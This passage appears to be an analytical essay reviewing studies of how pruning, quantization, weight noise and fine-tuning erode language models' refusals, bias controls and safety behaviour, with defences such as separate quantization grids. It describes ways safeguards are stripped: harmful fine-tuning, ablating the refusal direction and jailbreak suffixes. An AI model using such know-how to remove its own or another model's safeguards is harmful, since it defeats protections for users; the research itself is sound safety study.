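Their evidence about capability is thin. They tested only Llama 2, along one random direction, on exam questions in abstract algebra, American history and American foreign policy. The three curves had different shapes. The algebra score peaked a second time when the change was a fifth of the size of the weights, and the foreign policy score was slightly higher some distance from the trained weights than at the trained weights themselves. Random noise is unlikely to teach a model algebra, so these bumps are probably due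 to chance, and a test with bumps of this size cannot establish much about a gentle slope.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for skills too. They added noise of the same size to every weight in three models of about 7 or 8 billion weights, and tested general knowledge, school arithmetic, programming and refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge stayed at 76% and arithmetic at 84% until the noise reached 0.0015. Refusals stayed at 100% until 0.001. Programming fell from 88% to 80% at 0.003, then to 45% at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

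Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. Suppose a model gives the right answer to an exam question a probability of 90%, and growing noise lowers this to 80%, then 70%, then 60%. If the score is that probability, it falls steadily, but if the score depends only on the model's most likely answer, it stays at full marks until another answer becomes more likely, then drops to zero. Chen and colleagues scored the answers the models produced. They say Peng and colleagues scored skill by probability, though Peng and colleagues do not specify their method. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by probability, its curve became smooth as well.

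Both studies counted each refusal as a pass or a fail. Peng and colleagues therefore seem to have compared a refusal measure that hides gradual damage with a skill measure that shows it. The scoring probably explains most of the apparent contrast between steady intent and fading competence.

When refusals and skills were scored in the same kind of way, refusals did not consistently withstand more noise. In Llama and Qwen, the basins for refusals and general knowledge were about equally wide, and the basin for programming was narrower. In Mistral, the basin for refusals was much narrower than the one for general knowledge. Whether noise removes refusals or a skill first seems to depend on the model and the skill.

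Chen and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail scoring doesn't fully explain the basins, because the models often reworded their answers within a basin and still reached the right result. They also found that easier tests tend to have wider basins. The harmful requests in these studies are blunt, and a model's good conduct could have a much narrower basin in subtler cases, such as the landlord's letter that avoids mentioning the mould.

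Larger models withstood more noise. Chen and colleagues could hardly see a basin in the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, while the basin of the 32-billion version was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion version. Peng and colleagues likewise found a wider basin in Llama 2 with 13 billion weights than with 7 billion. One possible reason is that a large network has room for more copies of whatever it has learned. The pattern is a bad sign for anyone who distils a large model into a small one and then rounds its weights, since the small model may tolerate less rounding than the large one. But these studies compared models that developers had trained separately at each size, and did not follow one model as it shrank.

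### The worst direction

Chen and colleagues state, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave the refusals of Qwen2.5-7B exactly unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. In their raw scores, refusals are unchanged only up to 0.001 and no programming ability is left at 0.006, and their theoretical analysis gives a refusal basin width of 0.003. The 0.003 figure is safer to use.

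Whatever the right noise level is, the method estimates from a sample, like an opinion poll. The researchers drew 100,000 random samples, counted how many passed, and calculated what share of all directions could plausibly be harmful. Even if every sample had passed, about one direction in 20,000 could still have been harmful at the confidence level they used. A share that small hardly matters for accidental changes to the weights, but it matters for an optimizer, which needs to find only one harmful direction.

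Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction by adjusting the weights step by step to do as much damage as possible, while keeping the total change the same length as the random changes. Every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted, so the curves for different skills overlap. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, similarly found that refusals fail much sooner along the directions that harmful fine-tuning takes.

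Tolerance of random noise does guarantee some tolerance of directed changes. Take a model's average score *s* when its weights carry noise with standard deviation σ, and then move the weights by a distance *L* in any direction at all. A theorem that Chen and colleagues borrow from work on image classifiers ensures that the new average score, with the same noise, is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*s*) − *L*/σ),

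where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *x*.

The noisy versions of a model form a cloud around its weights. If someone moves the weights by much less than σ, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, and by the same amount whatever the direction of the move. Most noisy versions of the new model are therefore also plausible noisy versions of the old one.

If Qwen2.5-7B has an average refusal rate of 90% under noise with σ = 0.003, the theorem guarantees a rate of at least 61% after a directed change of length 0.003, and at least 24% after one of length 0.006. The noise has a length of about 0.003 × √(7 billion), or 251. The model therefore keeps most of its refusals after a random change of length 251, but the theorem gives a useful guarantee only for directed changes of a few thousandths. The shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured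 moved the weights by 0.071, far beyond that range. A model may well keep refusing after a longer directed change, but its tolerance of noise doesn't ensure that it will.

### Simple rules fill more of the weight space

The compression claim needs a connection between noise stability and simplicity, and none of this yet provides one. The best argument for a connection is about volume. If a rule is simple, many different settings of the weights should produce it. Those settings should then fill a large region, so a network in that region should still follow the rule when its weights change somewhat.

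In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested the first step on a network small enough to study by brute force. The network takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer, so there are 128 possible input combinations and 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible rules for answering them. The researchers set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which rule each setting produced. Some rules appeared again and again, and all of the common ones were simple. If all rules had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice.

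From the shape of the distribution, they estimated that the most common rule fills about 10^39 times as much of the weight space as the rarest. This is an extrapolation, because ten billion samples can reveal only about ten of those 39 orders of magnitude directly. They explain the pattern with a bound on *P*(*f*), the probability that random weights produce a rule *f*:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*).

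Here *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the rule's description length, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the rule. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of description halves the maximum share of the weight space that the rule can fill. Complicated rules therefore can't fill much of the space, but because the bound is only an upper limit, a simple rule may also fill very little.

Developers find weights by training, not by picking them at random, so it also matters where training ends up. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between ten thousand and a million small networks for each experiment, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and judging film reviews. They counted how often training produced each way of classifying the test examples. This frequency roughly matched the share of the weight space that each way filled, counting only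 weights that fitted the training data. The choice of training algorithm made a measurable but smaller difference. Training therefore tends to find solutions that fill a lot of the weight space, mainly because so many more settings of the weights produce them.

Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) connect the size of a rule's region to the stability of the network in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*. They examined the 1,000 rules that training found most often in the network with seven inputs. The rules that filled more of the weight space generally had flatter surroundings, so a small change in the weights did less harm. The rule that gives the same answer to every input had the flattest surroundings.

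But a rule's volume measures all the weight settings that produce it, wherever they are, while flatness describes the surroundings of one setting. Even if a rule has a large volume, a network that follows it can sit near the edge of that region, where a small change in the weights would alter its behavior. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled a network's weights as in Dinh's example and then continued to train it, its flatness soon returned to a typical value, so ordinary training seems to move away from such extreme cases. Simpler rules are more stable under noise on average, but simplicity doesn't reliably predict the stability of a particular network.

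### Measuring the room around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of the region around individual trained networks. They moved outwards from the trained weights in many random directions, measured how far they could go before the network's outputs changed by a set amount, and combined the distances. For a Pythia language model with 31 million weights, they estimated the chance that random weights would land in this region at 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. Computers usually store such weights with 16 or 32 bits each, so the volume estimate is probably too small, and the method tends to err in that direction. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

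Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. The second had the smaller volume. They could detect the difference without the images it had learned to fail on, even with training images on which the two classifiers behaved alike. They hope such measurements will eventually help reveal hidden behaviour in models.

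This is mildly encouraging for the compression claim. A disposition to help without exceptions may leave the weights more room to vary than a disposition to help with a few secret exceptions, because the exceptions take extra precision to store. But helpfulness would probably not have a larger volume than a simple wish for high marks, which needs no list of exceptions either.

A large region can still be narrow in some directions, which also reduces its tolerance of random noise. For example, one network's behaviour might survive a change of up to 1 along half of its directions but only 0.01 along the other half, while a second network's behaviour survives a change of up to 0.05 along every direction. If both regions are ellipsoids, their volumes depend on the geometric mean of these widths, which is 0.1 for the first network and 0.05 for the second. The first region is therefore larger by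 a factor of two for every weight, so the first network takes one bit less per weight to describe.

A random change moves the weights a little in every direction, including the narrow ones. Scherlis and Belrose show that in a network with very many weights, such a change leaves the region at a distance *R*, where 1/*R*² is the average of 1/(width)² over all directions. *R* is about 0.014 for the first network and 0.05 for the second. The first network, which has the shorter description, therefore withstands less than a third as much random noise as the second.

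### Stability that training adds

How well a network tolerates noise in its weights can depend more on how it was trained than on what it learned. Chen and colleagues trained two language models with 127 million weights on the same text, so the task was equally simple for both. They added fresh random noise to one model's weights at every training step, so that it had to predict well despite the noise. When tested without noise, the two models were almost equally good, with a loss of 3.11 for the noise-trained model and 3.05 for the ordinary one. With noise of 0.035 on every weight, the noise-trained model's loss rose to only 3.52, while the ordinary model's rose to 7.41.

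The evidence about longer training is mixed. Chen and colleagues saw the basin of a small model widen during pre-training. But Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume around the 31-million-weight Pythia model shrank during training, and Urdshals and colleagues found that copies of Pythia models saved later in training tolerated less rounding. Chen and colleagues also mention a study by Springer and colleagues suggesting that models with very long pre-training withstand noise less well. These studies measured different things in different models, so they may not conflict, but they don't support a general rule that further training makes a network more stable.

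The results on volume concern everything a network does on a set of inputs, rather than one disposition inside it, and a language model's full behaviour is far from simple. The weights that preserve only the model's intention to help must fill at least as much of the space as the weights that preserve all of its behaviour, because they have fewer conditions to meet. A defender of the compression claim can fairly conclude that the intention tolerates at least as much noise as the full behaviour. But the same is true of arithmetic or spelling, so the argument gives no reason to expect the intention to outlast any particular skill.

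Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring volume on a narrow set of inputs, such as mathematics problems. Ana could measure it on her questions that separate helpfulness from pleasing the grader and on questions about bridges, then compare the two. That would test the link between simplicity and stability for the disposition she cares about, rather than for the whole model.

She would still need to know how closely compression resembles random noise. If an engineer rounds weights to a grid with spacing *h*, and the rounding errors are spread evenly, their standard deviation is *h*/√12. A behaviour that withstands noise of 0.003 should therefore withstand a spacing of about 0.01. For weights between −0.08 and 0.08, that allows 16 levels, or 4 bits per weight. But rounding gives the same errors every time, and pruning sets the weights it removes to zero, so both are somewhat more harmful than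 noise in a random direction.

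## Pruning and quantization: what is lost first

Rounding and pruning follow rules that determine which parts of a network are damaged most, whereas random noise disturbs every weight in the same way, regardless of the weight's function.

When an engineer rounds weights in groups, the largest weight in each group sets the spacing between that group's levels. Suppose each group has 64 weights and 16 levels. If all 64 weights lie between −0.08 and 0.08, the levels are about 0.01 apart. If one of them is 0.8, the levels have to stretch from −0.8 to 0.8, so they are about 0.1 apart and the other 63 weights round to only two or three values.

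Which weights pruning removes depends heavily on the text the engineer uses to judge their importance. Wanda, a popular method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength (root mean square) of the signal it receives on some sample text, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives a signal of 10, but only on the one request in 10,000 that asks for something harmful. The signal's typical strength is 0.1, so the weight scores 0.05. A weight of 0.1 that receives a signal of 1 on every request scores 0.1. Wanda would remove the first weight before the second, although on the harmful request the first contributes 5 and the second only 0.1. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* that the score approximately minimises the average change in each layer's output,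 which does not guarantee that the network as a whole still computes the same thing.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. When the sample text Wanda used to score weights consisted of ordinary instructions with no safety-related prompts, the pruned model failed to refuse 13% of harmful requests that carried a suffix designed to defeat refusals. When the sample consisted of harmful requests and refusals, it failed to refuse 4%. The unpruned model failed to refuse 1%. The test had only 100 requests, but the difference is in the direction one would expect from Wanda's scoring method.

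### Rounding error compared with random noise

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared real rounding error with other errors of the same size. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% after 4-bit rounding.

Kaya then made six more copies of the model. Three had the same rounding errors, shuffled within each group of 64 weights, and three had Gaussian noise instead. The change in compliance in these copies ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points and averaged −1.1. Halving the real rounding errors lowered compliance by 5.8 points, about half the drop caused by the full errors. Reversing their signs seemed to raise compliance by 3.7 points, though this could be chance.

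The effect of a small rounding error is therefore roughly proportional to its size. Random errors shift a model in either direction equally often, so their effects nearly cancel when averaged over many copies. A real rounding error is fixed, so everyone who downloads the same 4-bit file gets the same shift. However, there were only six random copies, and the three shuffled ones averaged −4.8 points, so part of the drop may come from the sizes of the errors in each group rather than their exact arrangement.

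The rounded Llama model was stricter but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks. Qwen2.5, a model of the same size, became more compliant in a different test, and a third model showed no significant change. When Kaya rounded the Llama model with different software, its compliance did not change significantly either. The width of a model's weight-space basin indicates how much noise the model tolerates on average, but Ana can't use it to predict how a particular 4-bit copy of her assistant will behave.

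### Rounding the attention cache

Engineers also round the cache, the numbers a language model stores about earlier words in a conversation. For each word, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key determines how much attention the word receives from later words, and the value is the information passed to them. In a long conversation, the cache takes up most of the memory. Rounding it changes the network's internal activity, known as its activations, but leaves the weights untouched.

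Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the values in the KV cache of 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and tested the models on 1,894 prompts. They counted how many of each model's original refusals turned into compliance. They also measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely words.

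| Model | Bits | Refusals lost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% | 3% higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 1.7% | Rises to 31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% | Collapsed as well |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3% | Already 1,803 times higher at 6 bits |

Whether quantization damages refusals or competence first depends on the model. Mistral lost refusals while it could still predict text almost as well as before, but Llama kept refusing even after it became poor at predicting text. Gemma had lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits, then lost nearly everything at once. No bit width was safe for all of these models.

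The Llama result is the best evidence here for the compression claim, but it is weaker than it looks, because a model that has become very uncertain about ordinary text may still produce a stock apology when a prompt contains an alarming word. A refusal can therefore mean little in a damaged model. At 2 bits, a Yi model with 9 billion weights largely lost the ability to tell harmless prompts from unsafe ones. It refused 85.2% of harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

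Larger models could generally be compressed further before they lost their refusals. Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, kept its refusals at 4 bits, but a Qwen model with 72 billion weights lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits. Even at the milder setting of 8 bits, one number format available in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, removed 30.3% of the smaller Qwen model's refusals.

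### Why rounding error can swamp refusals

Xu and colleagues explain losses like Mistral's by geometry. The activity in a layer is a long list of numbers, so it can vary in thousands of directions. Predicting text draws on nearly all of them, while refusing seems to depend on only a few. Call the squared activity along a direction its energy, and let

α = average energy of a refusal direction / average energy of all directions.

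If rounding adds equal noise in every direction, then

signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × signal-to-noise ratio overall.

Suppose an average direction has an energy of 100 and the noise has an energy of 1. The overall signal-to-noise ratio is 100 to 1, so the model's predictions hardly change. If a refusal direction has only 0.01 times the average energy (α = 0.01), its signal is no stronger than the noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that α is between 0.001 and 0.01, which would make refusals 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable as the activity as a whole. They give this range as the one that would explain their results, so it doesn't independently confirm the account.

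The noise also depends on whether the channels in a layer, which are the individual numbers in a key or value, share one grid. A few outlier channels vary far more than the rest, and a shared grid has to cover the widest of them. If the widest channel has a range of 100 and the grid has 16 levels, each step is about 6.7. A refusal channel with a range of 2 can then fit inside a single step and lose all its information. With its own 16-level grid, its steps would be about 0.13.

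For reasonably fine rounding, Xu and colleagues prove that separate grids reduce the squared error in the refusal channels by a share of

1 − (average of *R_c*² / *R*²),

where *R_c* is the range of a refusal channel and *R* the range of the widest channel. With ranges of 2 and 100, the formula gives 99.96%, though it is only approximate for steps this coarse. If the refusal channels had a range of 90, they would be outliers themselves, and separate grids would reduce the error by only 19%.

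Gemma fits this account well. Using separate grids in its most sensitive layer prevented all the refusal losses caused by rounding that layer. Giving each group of 64 channels its own grid throughout the network lowered the refusal loss at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. Qwen fits less well. Separate grids prevented only about half the losses in its most sensitive layer, which suggests that its refusal channels partly overlap with the outliers. The theory explains why separate grids help Qwen so little, but not why its refusals are so fragile, since a shared grid represents outliers fairly finely. Qwen also lost the ability to predict text, so its refusals may have failed along with its other abilities.

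If Xu and colleagues are right about models such as Mistral, simplicity can make a disposition easier to lose. A rule that uses a few weak directions is simple in one sense, and moderate rounding can erase it, while a skill spread over thousands of directions loses only a little in each. But the rule is vulnerable because its signal is weak, so a rule that used one strong direction could be both simple and hard to erase.

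### Concentrated and distributed encodings

Xu and colleagues rounded one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits, leaving the others unchanged, to find out where refusals depend on the cache. In Qwen, rounding the first layer removed 68.8% of refusals, a pattern they call a concentrated encoding. In Mistral, rounding the most sensitive layer removed 34.2%, and rounding any one of 12 of the 32 layers removed more than 10%. The 9-billion-weight Yi model had the most distributed encoding, since rounding any one of 33 of its 48 layers removed more than 10%.

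Spreading a disposition through a network protects it only if the undamaged parts can do the work of the damaged ones. The eleven copies of a weight meet this condition because the intact copies outvote a few damaged ones, but a distributed encoding may work more like a chain, which fails if any link breaks. If a rule needs 12 layers to work and damage disables each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the rule survives only 28% of the time (0.9^12). Yi seems closer to a chain, since rounding any one of 33 of its 48 layers removed many refusals even though the other 47 were intact.

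An encoding concentrated in a few layers takes less memory to protect. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at full precision reduced the share of refusals lost at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and made the cache only 7% larger. The damage in Phi-3.5-mini was more spread out, and Xu and colleagues had to keep 15 layers at full precision. This made the cache 47% larger, and the model still lost 6.9% of its refusals at 3 bits, compared with 43.8% without protection.

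These experiments disturbed the cache, so they are only indirect evidence of how the weights store refusals. Other research from 2024 found that refusals can depend on a small share of a model's weights. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) changed this by gradually removing the units on which safe behaviour most depended and training the rest of the network to take over. The resulting models kept refusing much more reliably after deliberate pruning. The concentration of refusal in a few weights therefore results from how developers usually train models and is not a necessary feature of refusal.

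### When the refusal direction survives

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers improved or fell by less than 2 points. The 68-point drop was in a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

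That quality score measures how closely a model's text resembles reference answers, not whether the model can solve problems. It can rise by 8.5 points after compression discards most of the information in the weights, so it is a poor measure of competence. The nine cases show that refusals can disappear while the text still looks good, but not that the models were as capable as before.

In the main family of formats that Kadadekar tested, refusals changed by less than 3 points at 5 bits or more, according to an automatic judge. The same was true of one common 4-bit format. But seven of the nine bad cases came from AWQ and GPTQ, two other 4-bit methods, which use sample text to decide how to round. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model refused 23 points less often, whereas Kaya's showed no significant change on jailbreak prompts. The software and the prompts differed,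 so knowing that a model is "4-bit AWQ" isn't enough to predict how it will behave.

The models that lost their refusals still had a recognisable refusal direction. Researchers find this direction by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Kadadekar compared the direction before and after AWQ and GPTQ quantization. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every case, so the direction turned by less than about 14 degrees, even in the model whose refusals fell by 68 points.

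Chhabra and Khalili found that the direction still controlled refusals after compression. Removing it from the activity of compressed Llama models made them comply with far more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This held even for a version of Llama 2 with half its weights pruned by size alone, which failed to refuse 60% of plainly harmful requests, up from 16% before pruning. In four of the five pruned models, the direction was easiest to find at a different layer or word position than before, but in the quantized models its location did not change.

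Compression can preserve the refusal direction and still stop a model from refusing, because refusal also depends on how strong the signal is and how later layers respond to it. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activity along the refusal direction exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces 6. If compression weakens the signal to 4.5, the model complies, even though the direction's similarity to the original is still 1. The model would also comply if the signal stayed at 6 but the threshold rose to 7.

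*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) offers a similar explanation for mistakes by quantized AI agents. It treats rounding as roughly random noise in the scores a model gives to possible next words. Such noise seldom reverses a decision with a wide margin but often reverses a near tie. If many refusals had narrow margins before rounding, a model could lose them while its more confident answers stayed the same.

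Signal strength isn't a complete explanation either. Kaya found that rounding shifted both affected models' activity along the refusal direction in the way their behaviour suggested, but some copies whose behaviour hadn't changed showed shifts of similar size. Kadadekar found that the units most responsive to harmful requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other units, but this didn't distinguish the models that lost their refusals from those that kept them. Nobody can yet inspect a compressed model's refusal direction and reliably predict whether the model will refuse.

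Chhabra and Khalili propose restoring refusals in compressed models by artificially strengthening the surviving direction. It is reasonable to hope this works, but success would not show that the disposition had been there all along and needed only a stronger signal, as a defender of the compression claim could say. A disposition is a tendency to act, and a user who asks for something dangerous gets the same harmful answer whether the tendency has vanished or fallen below a threshold. The direction also separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which an ill-meaning assistant would need to do too, so its survival is better evidence that the model can still recognise harm than that it is still disposed to prevent it.

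### Deception and bias

Requests that involve deception are often subtler than the usual harmful requests. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) rounded the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 4 bits. The rounded model complied with 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7%, and with 19.0% of more plainly harmful ones, up from 14.7%. Its score for following explicit instructions fell by 1 point, while its success on real users' vaguer requests fell by 8.3 points. Each test used 300 prompts, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. How the loss of refusals compares with the loss of competence depends heavily on which of the two competence tests one uses.

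*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested social bias with 12,148 questions that don't contain enough information to answer. One might mention an older man and a younger man who both called a helpdesk, then ask which of them was bad with computers. The right answer is always that one can't tell. Rath and Maliakkal asked each question five times and looked at those on which the uncompressed model had never given the stereotyped answer. When rounded to 3 bits, Qwen2.5 gave the stereotyped answer at least once on 6.0% of these questions, Mistral on 17.7% and Phi-3.5-mini on 21.1%. At 4 bits, the figures were between 2.2% and 5.6%.

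Some of this probably comes from lost competence. A model that guesses among the three possible answers will pick the stereotype a third of the time, so guessing alone would introduce bias into questions that had none. Consistent with this, perplexity at 3 bits rose by 10% in Mistral, 27% in Qwen and 83% in Phi, and the models gave fewer stereotyped answers to the questions they had answered that way before compression. But Mistral chose the stereotype more often than guessing alone would explain.

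Pruning gave a sharper contrast in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, where Rath and Maliakkal used Wanda to remove half of the prunable weights from three models.

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Stereotyped answers before | Stereotyped answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% |

The same method, applied to the same degree, damaged good conduct first in one model and competence first in two others. Mistral's share of stereotyped answers rose by 83.7% while its perplexity barely changed. Gemma and Phi became much worse at predicting text but no more biased.

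When Rath and Maliakkal removed 70% of the weights, between 48% and 59% of the previously unbiased questions drew at least one stereotyped answer. The pruned models chose the stereotype 33% to 41% of the time, which is close to or somewhat above the rate for guessing, and their perplexity had risen by 63% to 657%. Mistral's rate of stereotyped answers fell from 51.9% to 40.5%, probably because pruning had made it less able to choose any kind of answer consistently, not because it had become fairer.

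### Broken text and misleading scores

Toxicity scores, which rate how hurtful a text is, show a similar reversal. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, found that ordinary pruning made Llama 2's answers most toxic when it removed 20% of the parts under test. The scores came back down at higher levels of pruning. Patel and colleagues warn that the text may only have become flatter and less coherent, since a garbled insult can score as less toxic than a fluent one. Someone who tested only the most heavily pruned model could conclude that pruning had made its answers less hurtful.

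Incoherence can also make a model look more harmful than it is. When Agnihotri and colleagues rounded a smaller Qwen3 model to 4 bits, its measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of repetitive, incoherent answers rose from 3% to 42%. For example, when asked for the meanest possible insult, it produced a loop of sentences about insinuations. Its coding score also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, so much of the apparent change in conduct was probably a loss of competence.

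To test models that answer questions about pictures, Elluru and colleagues paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones. They found that pruning sharply reduced genuine refusals, so broken text doesn't explain all the damage pruning does to good conduct.

### Whether the loss is inherent

Developers can design compression to preserve refusals. Patel and colleagues' method checks whether a prompt resembles known harmful ones. If so, it keeps the parts of the network that are most active on such prompts. With 30% of the eligible parts removed, Llama 2 refused 57% of a collection of jailbreak prompts, compared with 38% under the ordinary version of the method and 32% under random pruning.

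Rounding can also be designed to preserve good conduct. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model before rounding so that its predictions stayed close to those of the finished chat model and away from those of its pre-trained version. They concentrated on the words where the two versions disagreed most. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama 3.1 scored 60.1 on a safety test, compared with 57.5 for the best ordinary method and 62.6 for the uncompressed model. The new method thus recovered about half of the loss, with almost the same perplexity as the best ordinary method. On Qwen2, it gained only 0.3 points. The test scores accuracy on safety questions, so it measures what a model knows more than what it would do.

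Training after compression can also restore refusals, but which refusals return depends on the training examples. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from small language models. Before the removal, the models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, depending on the model family. Afterward, they refused 29% to 51%. The original Qwen model had refused 97% of unsafe prompts, but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining with safety examples restored both kinds of refusal, while retraining without them left the model refusing 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Someone who checked only refusals of unsafe prompts would think the model retrained with safety examples was fully repaired.

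Making a model smaller does not inherently remove its refusals. Gemma kept nearly all of its refusals at 2 bits once each group of channels had its own quantization grid, and some 4-bit formats did little harm while others did a great deal. But the compression claim predicts that helpful intent will survive because it is simple, without anyone having to protect it. Refusals often needed protection, and the methods that protect them do so by making safe conduct one of the things the engineer tries to preserve.

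*Q-realign* (2026) combines rounding with an attempt to restore alignment that a model has already lost. This can conflict with the usual aim of compression, because keeping the model accurate means holding its activations close to their old values, while restoring alignment means changing them. *Q-realign* therefore preserves the activations for harmless requests and changes those for harmful ones, which requires examples of both. Someone has to decide in advance which requests are harmful, and they could easily classify a landlord's request for a cheerful letter that leaves out the mould as harmless.

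## Further fine-tuning: changes that have a direction

Suppose the town council wants Ana's assistant to write in the council's house style, and somebody fine-tunes the model on a few thousand letters from the archive. For each batch of letters, the training program calculates a slope for each weight, which is how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. The list of these slopes is the gradient. In the simplest method, the program changes each weight in proportion to its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights that affect the loss most therefore change most, and those with no effect stay the same. For a small step of a given length, this direction lowers the loss on those letters the most.

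The steps also add up if they share a direction. A thousand steps in one direction move the weights 1,000 steps from where they began, while a thousand random steps largely cancel out and move them only about 32 (the square root of 1,000). Real fine-tuning falls somewhere between because the letters differ, but whatever they have in common pushes the weights the same way every time.

Fine-tuning on the archive moves the weights in a direction that improves the letters. This will damage the assistant's intention to help only if the letters and the intention depend on some of the same weights, and improving the letters changes those weights in a way that harms the intention. Random noise would almost always miss such a direction, for the geometric reasons given earlier, but training can follow it even if nobody intends the damage.

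### Harmless data that weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions with useful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the share of answers rated 5 before and after one pass through the data.

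| Model | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. In datasets like these, the assistant nearly always does what the user asks, so a model trained on them could learn to comply with everyone. It would then be giving users what they wanted when its developers wanted it to refuse, which is different from malice.

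The damage was uneven, with requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently more likely to get through than other kinds. A single disposition would probably weaken more evenly, so this looks more like Christiano's picture of many fragments. But the original safety training may just have covered some topics better than others.

Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 lowered it no further (22.1%). Deliberately harmful data acts much faster than harmless data. In the same study, a small number of harmful examples removed most of both models' refusals.

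### Three directions from one model

Chen and colleagues, who measured how much noise Qwen2.5-7B withstands, also shifted its weights in the directions produced by three kinds of fine-tuning. They scaled each shift to the same length as their random changes to make the results comparable.

One direction led to a version that Qwen's developers had trained further, presumably on data similar to the original. The basin in this direction looked much like the one for random noise. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, which differs more from the original data, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides. In the direction of a very short run on harmful data, refusals collapsed quickly while general knowledge, arithmetic and programming stayed intact.

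The harmful fine-tuning run removed good conduct and left competence in place. This is the clearest counterexample to the compression claim, which predicts that good conduct outlasts competence. A defender can fairly reply that the claim concerns compression, not sabotage. But developers routinely fine-tune compressed models to repair them, and they might use data like Alpaca.

Tolerance of noise does offer some protection during further fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their noise-trained model and its ordinary counterpart on Alpaca, the noise-trained model lost less of its earlier ability. The test measured skills in small models, so it is only weak evidence about intent in a large one.

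### The examples that do the damage

Some harmless examples weaken a model's refusals more than others. Bach and colleagues sorted the Dolly examples by the size of the gradient each one produced, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 3,000. The model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 5.8% after training on examples with mid-sized gradients, 12.7% after a random selection, and 18.4% after the examples with the largest gradients. The basin for its refusals also shrank least with the mid-sized gradients and most with the largest.

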